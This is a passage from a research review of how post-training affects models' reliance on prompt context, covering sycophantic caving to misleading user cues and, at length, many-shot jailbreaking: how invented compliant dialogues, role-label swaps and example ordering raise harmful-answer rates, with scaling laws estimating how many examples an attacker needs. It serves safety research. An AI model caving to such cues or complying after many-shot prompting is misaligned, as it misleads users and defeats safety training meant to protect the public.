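Eight to ten of the ten attention heads with the most influence on the choice between context and memory were the same before and after post-training, so the change didn't depend on a new set of heads. These heads affect the answer, since disabling the five heads that most favoured the context lowered context reliance by 31 to 83 points in the base models.

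A broader test suggests the same. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, wrote 3,462 false claims in 19 styles, including commands, rumours and appeals to authority. They counted a model as following a claim only if it accepted the false answer and rejected the true one. Across models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, base models were generally at least as likely as their chat versions to follow the claims. Qwen3-8B was a clear exception, as its chat version followed them 18.1 points more often than its base version.

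### Less trust in the context, or more confidence in memory?

A chat model could reject a false claim because the claim has less effect on it, or because it favoured the true answer more strongly to begin with. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, separate these possibilities with a margin:

margin = log P(true answer) − log P(false answer)

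A model changes its answer when the prompt lowers the margin below zero. A model that gives the two answers probabilities of 80% and 20% has a margin of about 1.4, and one that gives them 95% and 5% has a margin of about 2.9. A prompt that lowers both margins by 2 changes only the first model's answer.

One study tested 56 open models of 0.3 to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions that the models could already answer. Naming an expert who supported the wrong answer changed 55% of answers on average. Social details that didn't point to any answer, such as the user being a professor, changed fewer than 1%. Small chat models could be easier to sway than their base models, while large ones were usually harder to sway. When instruction tuning made models more robust, it did so mainly by strengthening their initial preference for the correct answer.

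A fall in context reliance is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to discount its context in general. The model may only have learned the disputed facts better, which would not protect it against a false claim about something it had never learned.

Pressure can still affect a strong chat model's answers. *OI-Bench* (Liou, Tang and colleagues, 2026) added an irrelevant fifth option to multiple-choice questions. When that option included a threat of a penalty or other harm for not choosing it, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 89% to 74%.

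### Why prompt format can reverse the result

Tests with misleading cues, such as a user writing "I think the answer is B", seem at first to show the opposite of the results on false facts. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (July 2026), Gupta, Zhang and colleagues concluded that post-training largely creates the tendency to follow cues. They used seven kinds of cue, including wrong worked examples and a fake earlier answer attributed to the model. They counted a model as having "caved" if it gave the right answer without the cue and the cued wrong answer with it.

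Llama 3.1 8B caved 11 times as a base model and 5,953 times as a chat model. In Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B, the base model's count was at most 4% of the chat model's. Only Qwen 2.5 7B caved less after post-training, with 5,580 cases before and 3,677 after. In OLMo 2's intermediate checkpoints, most of the change came from SFT, which raised the caving rate from 5.3% to 57.7%.

Three of the same researchers reached a different conclusion in October. Gupta and colleagues tested six pairs of models in chat format and in plain text, which both models in a pair can read. The table shows caving rates on questions that both models answered correctly without the cue.

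| Model | Base, plain text | Chat, plain text | Base, chat format | Chat, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 69.9% | 62.4% | 0% | 62.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.5% | 25.1% | 2.0% | 37.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.1% | 58.4% | 0% | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 50.8% | 19.3% | 45.9% | 14.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 24.8% | 7.8% | 20.5% | 14.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 33.1% | 43.0% | 19.4% | 77.4% |

Post-training appears to have taken Llama 3.1 from never caving to caving almost half the time in chat format, but to have made it cave less in plain text. Across the six pairs in plain text, caving fell significantly in four and rose in OLMo 2. It also fell slightly in Gemma 2 2B, but that could be chance.

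The July study tried to make the comparison fair by preparing the prompts with the chat model's tokenizer and giving both versions the same text, so that only the weights differed. But the same prompt can be much harder for one model than for the other. In the October tests, four of the six base models answered only 11% to 16% of questions correctly in chat format, even without a cue. A model that cannot handle the format may output the same letter almost regardless of the question. When that letter happened to be correct, the model would appear to resist every cue.

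This could also explain why Qwen was the exception in July. Its 7B base model could answer many questions in chat format, and its developers had used earlier chat models to filter the pretraining data and write some of it. The base model may already have learned enough about chats for the cues to work.

Gupta and colleagues then found that fine-tuning the Llama 3.1 8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a misleading cue, was enough to produce caving in chat format. On questions chosen because Meta's chat model caved on them, the fine-tuned model gave the cued answer 86% to 94% of the time, compared with 80% for a model trained on the full Tülu 3 mixture of 939,000 examples. Even without training, placing eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question had part of this effect. On 41 prompts, which paired 11 questions with different cues, the base model caved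 46% of the time after these turns and never after the same text without chat roles. The jump that SFT produced in OLMo 2 could therefore come largely from learning the chat format rather than learning to defer to users.

The researchers read each answer from the probabilities of the option letters, but for base models in plain text, this matched the written answer only 60% to 93% of the time. When they scored the written answers instead, every change kept the same direction, but the rise in OLMo 2 was no longer statistically significant.

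A comparison of base and chat models should therefore use the same format for both, check that both can do the task in that format without the misleading material, and repeat the test in another format. De Marez and colleagues gave chat models their own templates and base models plain text, so their estimate of the effect of instruction tuning includes any effect of the template. The chat-format results matter most for the risk to users, and in that format every chat model in the October study still followed the misleading material on at least 14% of the questions.

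## Why does safety training give way to enough examples in the prompt?

Safety training makes a harmful reply less likely before any examples are added to the prompt. In the main experiments, it did not slow the rise in that likelihood as examples were added. A many-shot jailbreak supplies hundreds of examples that all favor a harmful reply, whereas a false sentence or a misleading hint is a single piece of evidence.

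### From 5 examples to 256

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) built prompts from invented dialogues between a user and a compliant assistant, then recorded whether the target model complied with a new request at the end. They generated the dialogues with a model trained to follow instructions but not to refuse. The attack needed a developer interface, because the ChatGPT and Claude apps did not let users insert an invented conversation history.

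The researchers ran most of their tests on Claude 2.0, a model from 2023. The table shows how often it gave a harmful answer to four kinds of question.

| Examples in the prompt | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
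| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

Anil and colleagues summarize their results as no effect at 5 examples and a consistent effect at 256, though Claude 2.0 still refused more than half of the violent or hateful requests at 205 examples. The attack's success rate was still rising in the longest prompts, which had nearly 70,000 tokens.

Two other tests produced the unwanted behaviour almost every time. One used yes-or-no questions about personality traits such as psychopathy, and the other used harmless questions that the invented assistant answered with insults. On the personality questions, about 128 examples were enough to change the answers of all five models tested: Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B.

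### The power law

A success rate reveals little while an attack almost never works. An attack that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts and one that succeeds once in 10,000 both look like complete failures in a test of a few hundred questions. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the NLL of particular harmful replies (lower means likelier). The average followed a power law:

NLL = *C* × *n*^(−*α*) + *K*

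Here *n* is the number of examples, *C* sets the starting level, and the exponent *α* determines how quickly more examples lower the NLL. *K* is the floor that the NLL approaches as *n* grows. If *K* is zero and *α* is 0.5, four times as many examples halve the NLL. If *K* is zero, the law is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes. *C* determines the line's height, or intercept, and *α* determines how steeply it falls.

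The researchers treat the intercept as a guide to how the model behaves with no examples, although the formula has no finite value at *n* = 0. When *K* is zero, *C* is the NLL after one example. They also tried a "bounded" version that replaces *n* with 1 + *n* ÷ *n*₀, where *n*₀ is a constant. This version is finite at *n* = 0, and it fit the personality results well even with few examples.

Neither formula can be relied on for much longer prompts. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) tested four small open models on harmless tasks and found that their performance improved and then declined as the number of examples grew. It dropped sharply beyond about 900 examples, even in larger models.

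### Why harmless tasks matter

Anil and colleagues found the same kind of curve on six sets of harmless questions, which covered logic, common sense and trivia. They tested the base model from which Anthropic made Claude 2.0. The model could therefore learn from examples in the prompt in this way before any safety training, which suggests that the jailbreak relies on ordinary in-context learning.

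A shared curve is only suggestive, because different processes can produce power laws. The researchers strengthen the case with a simplified model of how a transformer could learn from examples:

1. Early layers gather the information in each example onto its last token.
2. An attention head gives those last tokens equal weight and averages their values.
3. Later layers use the average to answer the final question.

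With few examples, the average depends heavily on which ones are in the prompt. As *n* grows, the average varies less, and the gap between the expected success rate and its limit shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. Dilution of the attention sink can produce a similar curve, because the sink's influence also shrinks roughly as 1/*n*. The simplified model predicts an exponent of 1 in the basic case, but the measured exponents varied with model size, so it shows only that simple averaging can produce a power law, not that Claude 2.0 works this way.

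In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare the examples to a temporary round of fine-tuning on harmful data. They recorded the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B for one harmful question while varying the number of examples before it. After one example, the activations resembled those for other harmful questions, but after 16 they resembled those for harmless questions. The results for 2, 4 and 8 examples fell in order between the two.

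The researchers argue mathematically that each example shifts the activations roughly as a training step would. But their formula averages the shifts instead of adding them up, so it does not explain why more examples have a stronger effect. The measurements are better evidence than the theory, although a change in activations that accompanies a jailbreak may not cause it.

If the attack relies on ordinary in-context learning, developers cannot remove that ability without harming users who depend on it. Post-training may even improve it. In *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models beat their base versions at detecting illicit promotions when each prompt contained 32 examples. The comparison didn't vary the number of examples, so the gap could come from better instruction-following rather than faster learning from the examples.

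### What SFT and reinforcement learning changed

Anil and colleagues fitted the power law at several points during the post-training of their models. As SFT and reinforcement learning progressed, the NLL of harmful replies rose at the start of the curve, so those replies became less likely when the prompt contained few or no examples. The exponent did not fall, and the floor *K* did not change noticeably. (The paper describes the intercept as decreasing in one caption and increasing in the main text, but the NLL rose.)

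A worked example shows why the exponent matters. If *K* is zero, the number of examples an attacker needs to bring the NLL down to a target *L* is:

*n* = (*C* ÷ *L*)^(1/*α*)

Suppose *C* is 20, the target is 2 and *α* is 0.5. The attacker needs 10², or 100, examples. If safety training raises *C* by half, to 30, the attacker needs 15², or 225, which is 1.5^(1/*α*) = 2.25 times as many. If training instead leaves *C* at 20 and halves *α* to 0.25, the attacker needs 10⁴, or 10,000.

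At 300 tokens per example, the original attack takes 30,000 tokens. Raising *C* increases that to 67,500, which still fits easily in a modern context window. Halving the exponent instead increases it to 3 million, which is too many for a million-token window.

A higher starting level can still help, and it helps much more when the exponent *α* is small. With *α* at 0.1, raising *C* by half multiplies the number of examples an attacker needs by about 58. Anil and colleagues accept that this could be enough protection for a model with a limited context window, but they worry that an attacker could combine the examples with another jailbreak that lowers the starting level again.

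The evidence that post-training does not change the exponent is incomplete because the charts leave out the base model. The earliest SFT measurement comes a tenth of the way through training, and the reinforcement learning measurements start 20% or 30% of the way through, so the charts would not show any earlier change. However, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B directly in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* and reached a similar conclusion.

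The second weakness is that NLL measures the probability of one exactly worded reply. The charts cover insults, with NLLs of roughly 100 to 160, and deceptive content, with NLLs of more than 500. If a model had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of replying with any insult, that would account for about 9 of the NLL for an insult, and the specific wording would account for the rest. Part of the fall in NLL may therefore come from the model picking up the style of the example answers. There is little reason for safety training to slow that kind of learning, so a steady exponent is weaker evidence about compliance than it seems.

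The yes-or-no questions avoid this problem because their answers are so short, and the results on them also followed a power law. But the charts that track the exponent during training do not include these questions. The rising success rates do show that fully trained models became more likely to comply, not just better at matching a style.

The researchers also checked whether reinforcement learning had raised the NLL merely by making the model's probabilities more extreme, which would make any unusual reply less likely. They tried to undo this by adjusting the softmax temperature, which controls how evenly probability is spread across tokens. The best temperature reversed only a small part of the rise in NLL.

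A study of OLMo 3.1 32B suggests that post-training can change how examples in the prompt affect a model, as well as its baseline tendency to comply with harmful requests. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) tested copies of the model saved after three stages of training, using prompts that mixed examples of an assistant answering harmful requests with examples of it answering ordinary ones. After SFT, adding ordinary examples made the model more likely to comply with a harmful request, as if any helpful answer counted as evidence for complying. After DPO, the ordinary examples had no detectable effect, and they still had none after a final stage of reinforcement learning, which also lowered compliance overall. The harmful examples made the model more likely to comply after every stage.

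### Prompt format and model size

Changing the format of the dialogue affected the model much as safety training did. Anil and colleagues swapped the user and assistant labels, translated them, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". In the insults test, each change moved the starting level substantially but barely affected the exponent. If anything, the changes made the attack more effective, which the researchers suggest may be because safety training didn't cover the unfamiliar formats.

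They also replaced the labels with unrelated words and examined the model's activations. Over the first few exchanges, the activations for these words came to resemble those for the real labels. The model was learning the format from the context as well as the behaviour.

The slope of the power law can depend on the format, at least in some models and on some tasks. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) reproduced the power law in Llama 3.1 8B, then replaced the model's special role markers with imitations. The slope stayed the same in the insults test, as it had for Anil and colleagues. In three tests with harmful questions, the imitation markers made the slope flatter. They also made the attack less effective, which is the opposite of what Anil and colleagues found.

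Anil and colleagues compared several Claude 2.0 models of different sizes, all trained with reinforcement learning. On many tasks, the larger models had larger exponents and needed fewer examples for the same chance of success. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), offers the explanation that larger models tend to be better at in-context learning in general.

How strongly the exponent depends on model size may depend partly on which curve researchers fit. In an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, a more complex law fitted two harmless tests well with the same exponent for every model, and only the floor changed with size. Larger models are better at the task under both laws, but they learn faster from each additional example only under the simpler law.

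### Results on newer models

Many newer models remain vulnerable to harmful examples, though to very different degrees. Chen and colleagues tested several models with 32 to 256 examples. The attack success rate for Qwen 2.5 7B rose from 22.0% to 39.5%, while Llama 3.1 8B peaked at 63.5% with 64 examples. Two larger models were more resistant, with rates at 256 examples of 10.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% for DeepSeek-V3. The figures for the two small models are uncertain because the paper's main results list the same peak values at 32 examples.

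Dai and Patel used up to 128 examples and 1,404 harmful requests. When they held the number of examples constant and raised the harmful share, compliance generally increased in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3.1 32B and Gemma 4 31B. It stayed low in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B whatever the mixture, so 128 harmful examples do not overcome every chat model's safety training. Dai and Patel suspect that OpenAI trained this model to resist such attacks.

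In *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5, the most recent commercial models in these studies, with up to 12 examples. The table shows success rates for their text attack on these models and two open ones.

| Model | No examples | 4 examples | 8 examples | 12 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10.8% | 29.2% | 35.7% | 46.9% |
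| Gemini 3.5 | 19.3% | 37.6% | 40.1% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 37.0% | 52.0% | 63.8% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 20.8% | 40.6% | 49.3% | 60.3% |

These rates are much higher than Claude 2.0's at similar numbers of examples, but that doesn't mean newer models are easier to attack, because Zhang and colleagues used different questions and altered their examples to make them more effective. The rise from left to right is more informative than the absolute rates.

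The 12 examples raised the larger Qwen model's rate by 39 points and the smaller one's by 35, but the larger model started from a lower rate and was still safer at the end. So even if larger models learn faster from examples, better safety training or a lower starting point can outweigh that difference when the prompt is short.

### More examples, or more distance?

Adding examples also makes the prompt longer, so the attack could grow stronger because there are more examples, because the prompt is longer, or because distant examples retain their influence. The power law alone cannot distinguish these explanations, or show that post-training changed how the model uses distant text. Anil and colleagues' simplified model gives every example equal attention, near or far, and still produces a power law.

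Dai and Patel tested the effect of position separately from quantity by rearranging 32 harmful and 32 ordinary examples. In the three vulnerable models, compliance was highest when the harmful examples came last, just before the final request. It was higher than when they came first by about 35 points in Gemma 4 31B, 19 in Llama 3.1 8B and 13 in OLMo 3.1 32B. Putting them in the middle had almost the same effect as putting them first.

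Nearby examples therefore seem to matter most, which fits the preference for recent material that Xu and colleagues found on harmless tasks. But when the harmful examples came first, the 32 ordinary examples between them and the request could also have lowered compliance by setting a safer pattern. The study did not include base models, so its results don't establish whether post-training strengthened or weakened the preference for recent material.

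In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the number of examples from the effect of their total length. They filled the same 128,000 tokens with 2,048 short examples, 512 medium ones or 128 long ones. In Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models, the attack success rate depended more on the number of tokens than on the number of examples. As the prompt grew longer, the rate typically reached an early peak at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and then rose again near the maximum length.

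Harmless examples worked at least as well as harmful ones, especially in Llama models. If a model were only copying the behaviour in the examples, harmless ones should have been much less effective. Kim and colleagues conclude that the attack depends mainly on length.

But most of their prompts, unlike those in a plain many-shot attack, began with an instruction designed to get around the model's safety training. With a neutral instruction, the models largely resisted until the context approached its maximum length. Much of the experiment therefore measures how added text changes the effect of that jailbreak instruction.

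Dai and Patel used no such instruction and presented their examples as real turns in a conversation. In this setup, adding ordinary examples made Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B less likely to comply with a harmful request, even though the prompt became longer. For these two models, at least, the examples' content mattered more than the length they added.

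## Does safety training change what a model learns from examples, or only where it starts?

Safety training mostly changes where a model starts, but it probably also changes some of what the model learns from examples. The main evidence about the starting point comes from Arora and colleagues, who replaced the power law with a formula based on Bayes' theorem that separates a model's initial leaning from the effect of each example. Researchers can use it to check which of the two post-training has changed.

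### Odds that grow with each example

Bayes' theorem is a rule for updating a belief given new evidence. It is easiest to apply to odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.1 means odds of 1 to 9. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that evidence if the belief is true divided by its probability if the belief is false. The odds are called prior odds before any evidence and posterior odds afterwards.

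Arora and colleagues treat a model as a mixture of behaviours, such as complying with harmful requests and refusing them. Each example in the prompt is evidence about which behaviour the text is following. With two behaviours, the probability of a harmful reply after *n* examples is:

[*r* × *a*^(*kn* + 1) + (1 − *r*) × *b*^(*kn* + 1)] ÷ [*r* × *a*^(*kn*) + (1 − *r*) × *b*^(*kn*)]

*r* is the prior probability of the complying behaviour. A harmful reply has probability *a* under the complying behaviour and a lower probability *b* under the refusing one. The efficiency coefficient *k* is the number of full Bayesian updates each example counts as. Arora and colleagues fit *k* to the data because models process examples token by token and some examples are more informative than others.

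The two terms in the denominator are the weights of the two behaviours after *n* examples. Dividing the first by the second gives the posterior odds of the complying behaviour:

odds after *n* examples = *r* ÷ (1 − *r*) × (*a* ÷ *b*)^(*kn*)

Every example therefore multiplies the odds by the same factor, (*a* ÷ *b*)^*k*. As examples accumulate, the complying behaviour gets almost all of the weight, and the probability of a harmful reply levels off at *a*, which can be well below 100%.

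Safety training could lower the prior, weaken the factor or lower the ceiling. If it only lowers the prior, examples have the same effect as before, and the attacker just needs more of them.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, had already used a similar mixture to prove that a prompt can bring out bad behaviour however rare it was at first. Such a prompt exists whenever the badly behaved part of the mixture has a prior above zero and text typical of it keeps adding at least a fixed average amount of evidence per sentence. They also saw preliminary signs that RLHF makes bad behaviour easier to distinguish from good, in which case each example would count for more after training. But a context window is finite, so it matters how long the prompt has to be.

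### What a hundredfold cut in the prior buys

Suppose each example doubles the odds of a behaviour. A behaviour with a prior of 0.1 starts at odds of 1 to 9 and reaches even odds after about 3.2 examples, because 2^3.2 is roughly 9. With a prior of 0.001, it starts at 1 to 999 and reaches even odds after about 10 examples. The attacker therefore needs about seven more examples when the prior is a hundred times lower, and another hundredfold cut would add about seven more.

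Under the power law, the same cut multiplies the number of examples needed instead of adding to it. With an exponent of 0.5 and a floor of zero, lowering the reply's probability after one example from 10% to 0.1% triples its starting NLL, from 2.3 to 6.9. The number of examples needed then rises by a factor of nine.

| Examples needed to reach 50% | Starting at 10% | Starting at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
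| Bayesian law, each example doubles the odds | 3.2 | 10 |
| Power law, exponent 0.5 | 11 | 99 |

Cutting the prior odds a hundredfold adds few examples to the attack here only because each example is so strong. If each one raised the odds by 2% instead of doubling them, the same cut would require more than 230 extra examples. Halving *k* would double the total number an attacker needs, whatever the prior.

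### Small models trained on synthetic data

A prior fitted to a commercial model is hard to check because nobody knows the model's true prior. Arora and colleagues therefore trained small transformers, with 8 to 114 million parameters, on artificial text. Five random processes each generated a fifth of the text, and each process had its own pattern of which symbols tend to follow which. To test a model, they gave it a prompt containing a series of short sequences from one process and had it predict the last symbol of the next sequence.

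Models with only one or two layers could not learn from the examples. In deeper models, the fitted priors were roughly equal for the five processes, as they should have been, and longer examples produced a higher efficiency coefficient. These results suggest that the parameters measure something real.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on text from one process, as a stand-in for training that favours one behaviour over others. Small amounts of SFT moved the prior sharply towards that process but left the models' knowledge of the other four largely intact. Larger models needed more SFT before their priors shifted. With enough training, knowledge of the other processes deteriorated too, so even in this simple setting SFT could change more than the prior.

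Differences in training computation can easily distort comparisons between model sizes. When every model trained for the same number of steps, the small ones were undertrained, and SFT appeared to change their knowledge much faster than it changed larger models' knowledge. Most of that difference disappeared when every model received the same amount of computation.

DPO did broader damage. The preferred responses came from the favoured process and the rejected ones from the other four, but training lowered the probability of correct symbols for all five, including the favoured one. Lambert describes a similar side effect of DPO, in which the preferred response also becomes less likely.

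The formula also became less accurate with more post-training. Its typical error was 2.8% of the average probability for the pretrained models, 7.0% for the SFT models and 8.5% for the DPO models. Its parameters are therefore least reliable for the DPO models, where the question about safety training matters most.

### Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training

Arora and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B on two reasoning tests, three sets of yes-or-no questions about unpleasant personality traits, and a set of harmful requests paired with compliant replies. Post-training lowered the prior on all four kinds of unsafe behaviour, but with enough examples the posterior still rose to nearly one. They take this as further evidence that instruction tuning changes only how strongly a model favours each behaviour at the start and leaves its knowledge of the behaviour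 intact. They suggest that this may be because instruction tuning uses so much less computation than pretraining.

The other fitted parameters do not support as strong a conclusion. The table shows the efficiency coefficient and the ceiling for the four unsafe behaviours. The personality tests have a range of ceilings because the researchers fitted separate values for answers that show the trait and answers that do not.

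| Test | Efficiency, base | Efficiency, chat | Ceiling, base | Ceiling, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.015 | 0.035 | 85% | 39% |
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 | 61–62% | 99–100% |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 | 53–62% | 98–100% |
| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 | 61–63% | 99–100% |

Even if the complying behaviour had all of the posterior weight, the chat model would give the harmful reply to a harmful request only 39% of the time, compared with 85% for the base model. A lower prior cannot account for this lower ceiling, because the complying behaviour has all of the weight in both cases.

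On the personality tests, efficiency fell by more than half, which on its own would make the chat model learn more slowly from each example. But the ceilings rose, which would make it learn faster. The effect of an example also depends on *b*, so we can't tell from the efficiency coefficient alone whether learning became faster or slower. The base model's performance degraded in the tests, which may have distorted its parameters.

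Another problem is that Arora and colleagues measured harmful behaviour by the probability of one three-word opening that every example reply shared. They did not check whether the model complied, and a model can learn an opening without learning to comply. When Dai and Patel began every example reply with a cheerful offer to help, the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B copied that opening in 51.5% of its refusals. Gemma 4 31B did so in only 0.1% of its refusals, so the size of the problem depends on the model.

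The law also fits the harmful requests worst. In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, the law's typical error was 19% of the average probability on those requests, compared with about 2% on the personality tests. In Gemma 2B, the error on harmful requests was larger than the average probability.

Other formulas do about as well as the Bayesian law. Across seven chat models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the average error was 16.3% for the Bayesian law, 16.8% for the power law, 16.4% for its bounded version and 16.0% for a logistic curve. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. On the synthetic data, the Bayesian law best predicted the rest of a curve from its first 5%, with an error of 4.9% compared with 6.2% for the power law. Given the first 10%, the power law was slightly better on average.

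Arora and colleagues consider a Bayesian interpretation compatible with how language models behave, but they don't claim to have proved that the models are Bayesian learners, because the rival laws fit equally well. A good fit can't establish much more than compatibility, and the comparison before and after post-training covers only one pair of models.

### Post-training changes few token choices

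An earlier result also suggests that post-training leaves most of a model as it was. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had the chat version of Llama 2 7B answer 1,000 questions, then checked how the base model ranked each token of the answers, given the same preceding text. The base model ranked the token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. Two other pairs of models showed similarly few changes.

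The tokens that did change were mostly greetings, connecting words, apologies and safety warnings, while the facts in an answer usually came from tokens the base model also ranked first. The two models' predictions became more alike further into the response. Lin and colleagues also found that a system prompt and three carefully written examples could help some base models match their tuned versions on a general chat test. This makes it seem less surprising that a few hundred examples can remove some of what post-training adds.

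A small share of changed tokens can still have a large effect. The base model ranked each token after seeing everything the chat model had written before it. Once a response has opened with an apology, either model is likely to continue with a refusal, so the later tokens count as unchanged even though the first one decided the outcome. The test supports the idea that post-training mostly changes which behaviour a model starts with, but it did not vary the number of examples in the prompt, so it does not show how quickly examples can reverse that choice.

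### When later examples count for less

More recent work supports the separation between a starting point and accumulating evidence, though with an important change to the formula. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, used yes-or-no personality questions with up to 128 examples. They modelled the odds of an answer that matched the examples as:

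log odds after *n* examples = log prior odds + *g* × *n*^(1 − *α*)

Here *g* sets the strength of the evidence, and a positive *α* makes each additional example count for less than the one before. In the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.97 to 0.98 with the models' actual probabilities on held-out data. The formula also worked for Llama 3.1 70B, which picked up the traits after only a few examples.

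A lower prior gives much more protection under this formula. If the first example again doubles the odds and *α* is 0.5, an attacker needs 10 examples to reach even odds from a prior of 0.1 and 99 from a prior of 0.001, almost the same numbers as under the power law. If every example counted as much as the first, the same hundredfold cut in the prior would add only seven examples. A model can therefore combine a prior with evidence, as in Bayes' theorem, and still need many more examples to overcome a lower prior.

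Bigelow and colleagues also changed the starting point directly, by adding a vector to the model's activations. They calculated the vector from the average difference between answers that showed a trait and answers that did not. Within a limited range, adding it moved the learning curve left or right, as a change in the prior should. Stronger interventions pushed the answers towards chance, and in one other model the vector had no clear effect.

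The experiment shows that steering can shift a model's starting point while leaving its response to examples mostly unchanged. The study did not include base models, so it does not show that safety training works the same way. The held-out data also came from the same tests at other steering strengths, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve than on a new task.

Zhang and colleagues applied the same account to models that accept images. They found that a mixture of two behaviours described one model's activations better than mixtures of one, three or four.

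### Signs that post-training changes the updating too

Arora and colleagues' formula gives an example the same weight wherever it appears in the prompt. That can't be right for the models in which Dai and Patel changed compliance by up to 35 points just by moving the harmful examples. Researchers can measure how much older evidence counts more cleanly with coin flips, because they can calculate the correct answer exactly.

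Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, showed models 100 coin flips. The first 50 came from a coin that landed heads 75% of the time, and the last 50 from a coin that landed heads 25% of the time. Ordinary Bayesian updating, which counts every flip equally, did not match the models' predictions. A version that discounts older flips matched them much better, and in some cases almost perfectly. It multiplies the running totals of heads and tails by a number below one before adding each new flip. A discount of 0.9 gives a memory of roughly 10 flips, since the weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on add up to 10. The table shows the best-fitting discounts and the memories they imply.

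| Model | Discount, base | Discount, chat | Memory, base | Memory, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.47 | 8.4 flips | 1.9 flips |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 0.31 | 2.0 flips | 1.4 flips |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 0.91 | 3.2 flips | 11.2 flips |

Post-training shortened the memory in two model pairs and lengthened it in the third. In all three, it changed how the model weighted older evidence, which is different from changing the prior. The direction of the effect is uncertain with so few pairs. The memory lengths also can't apply directly to jailbreaks, because a model with a two-flip memory would gain almost nothing from its hundredth example, whereas Claude 2.0's compliance was still rising at 205 examples.

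The researchers also found almost no correlation between the attention a group of flips received and the accuracy of the model's estimate. This is another reason not to treat a passage's share of attention as a measure of its influence.

Larger models are not necessarily closer to the Bayesian ideal. In a similar coin test from *BayesBench* (2026), models' estimates usually moved in the right direction as they saw more flips. Smaller models' estimates often stayed too close to 50%, while larger models often became too confident.

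Chat models can also be worse than base models at adapting to examples. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B on tasks in which the examples have to override a model's expectations, such as predicting one person's survey answers. Post-training significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On ordinary tests of knowledge and ability, it lowered accuracy in 2 of 24 comparisons and raised it in 8.

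An unfamiliar prompt format is unlikely to explain the losses, because the researchers tried three formats with each chat model and kept the best result. They suggest that instruction tuning may create strong priors that are hard to override with examples. That would fit the idea that tuning changes only where the model starts. But their prompts had at most 1,024 tokens, which left room for few examples, and with so few, a model with a strong prior looks much like one that learns slowly.

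Ordinary examples stopped raising OLMo 3.1 32B's compliance with harmful requests after DPO, which is the clearest sign of a change in how the model learns from examples. Dai and Patel's fitted formula implies that 32 ordinary examples multiplied the odds of compliance by about 1.4 after SFT and by 0.96 after DPO, the latter statistically indistinguishable from no effect. A lower prior alone would not produce that change, because it would reduce the odds by the same factor however many ordinary examples the prompt contained.

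## Can further training or prompting stop many-shot jailbreaks?

Several defences hold many-shot jailbreaks to success rates of a few percent in tests. It is harder to show that a defence slows the model's learning from the examples in the prompt, and the clearest evidence comes from one small model and prompts of at most 48 examples. If a defence only makes the jailbreak less likely to work with few examples, an attacker can beat it by writing a longer prompt. A lasting defence has to slow the rise in the likelihood of a harmful answer as examples are added, or limit how high it can go.

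### Training on harmless replies to the attack

Anil and colleagues tried training a model to respond harmlessly to many-shot jailbreaks. They built prompts with 1 to 10 examples, using every combination of harmless and harmful questions and answers, and paired each prompt with a harmless final reply. After SFT on these prompts, they tested the model with up to 30 examples. Harmful replies started out less likely, but additional examples raised their likelihood about as fast as before SFT, even after roughly a billion tokens of training.

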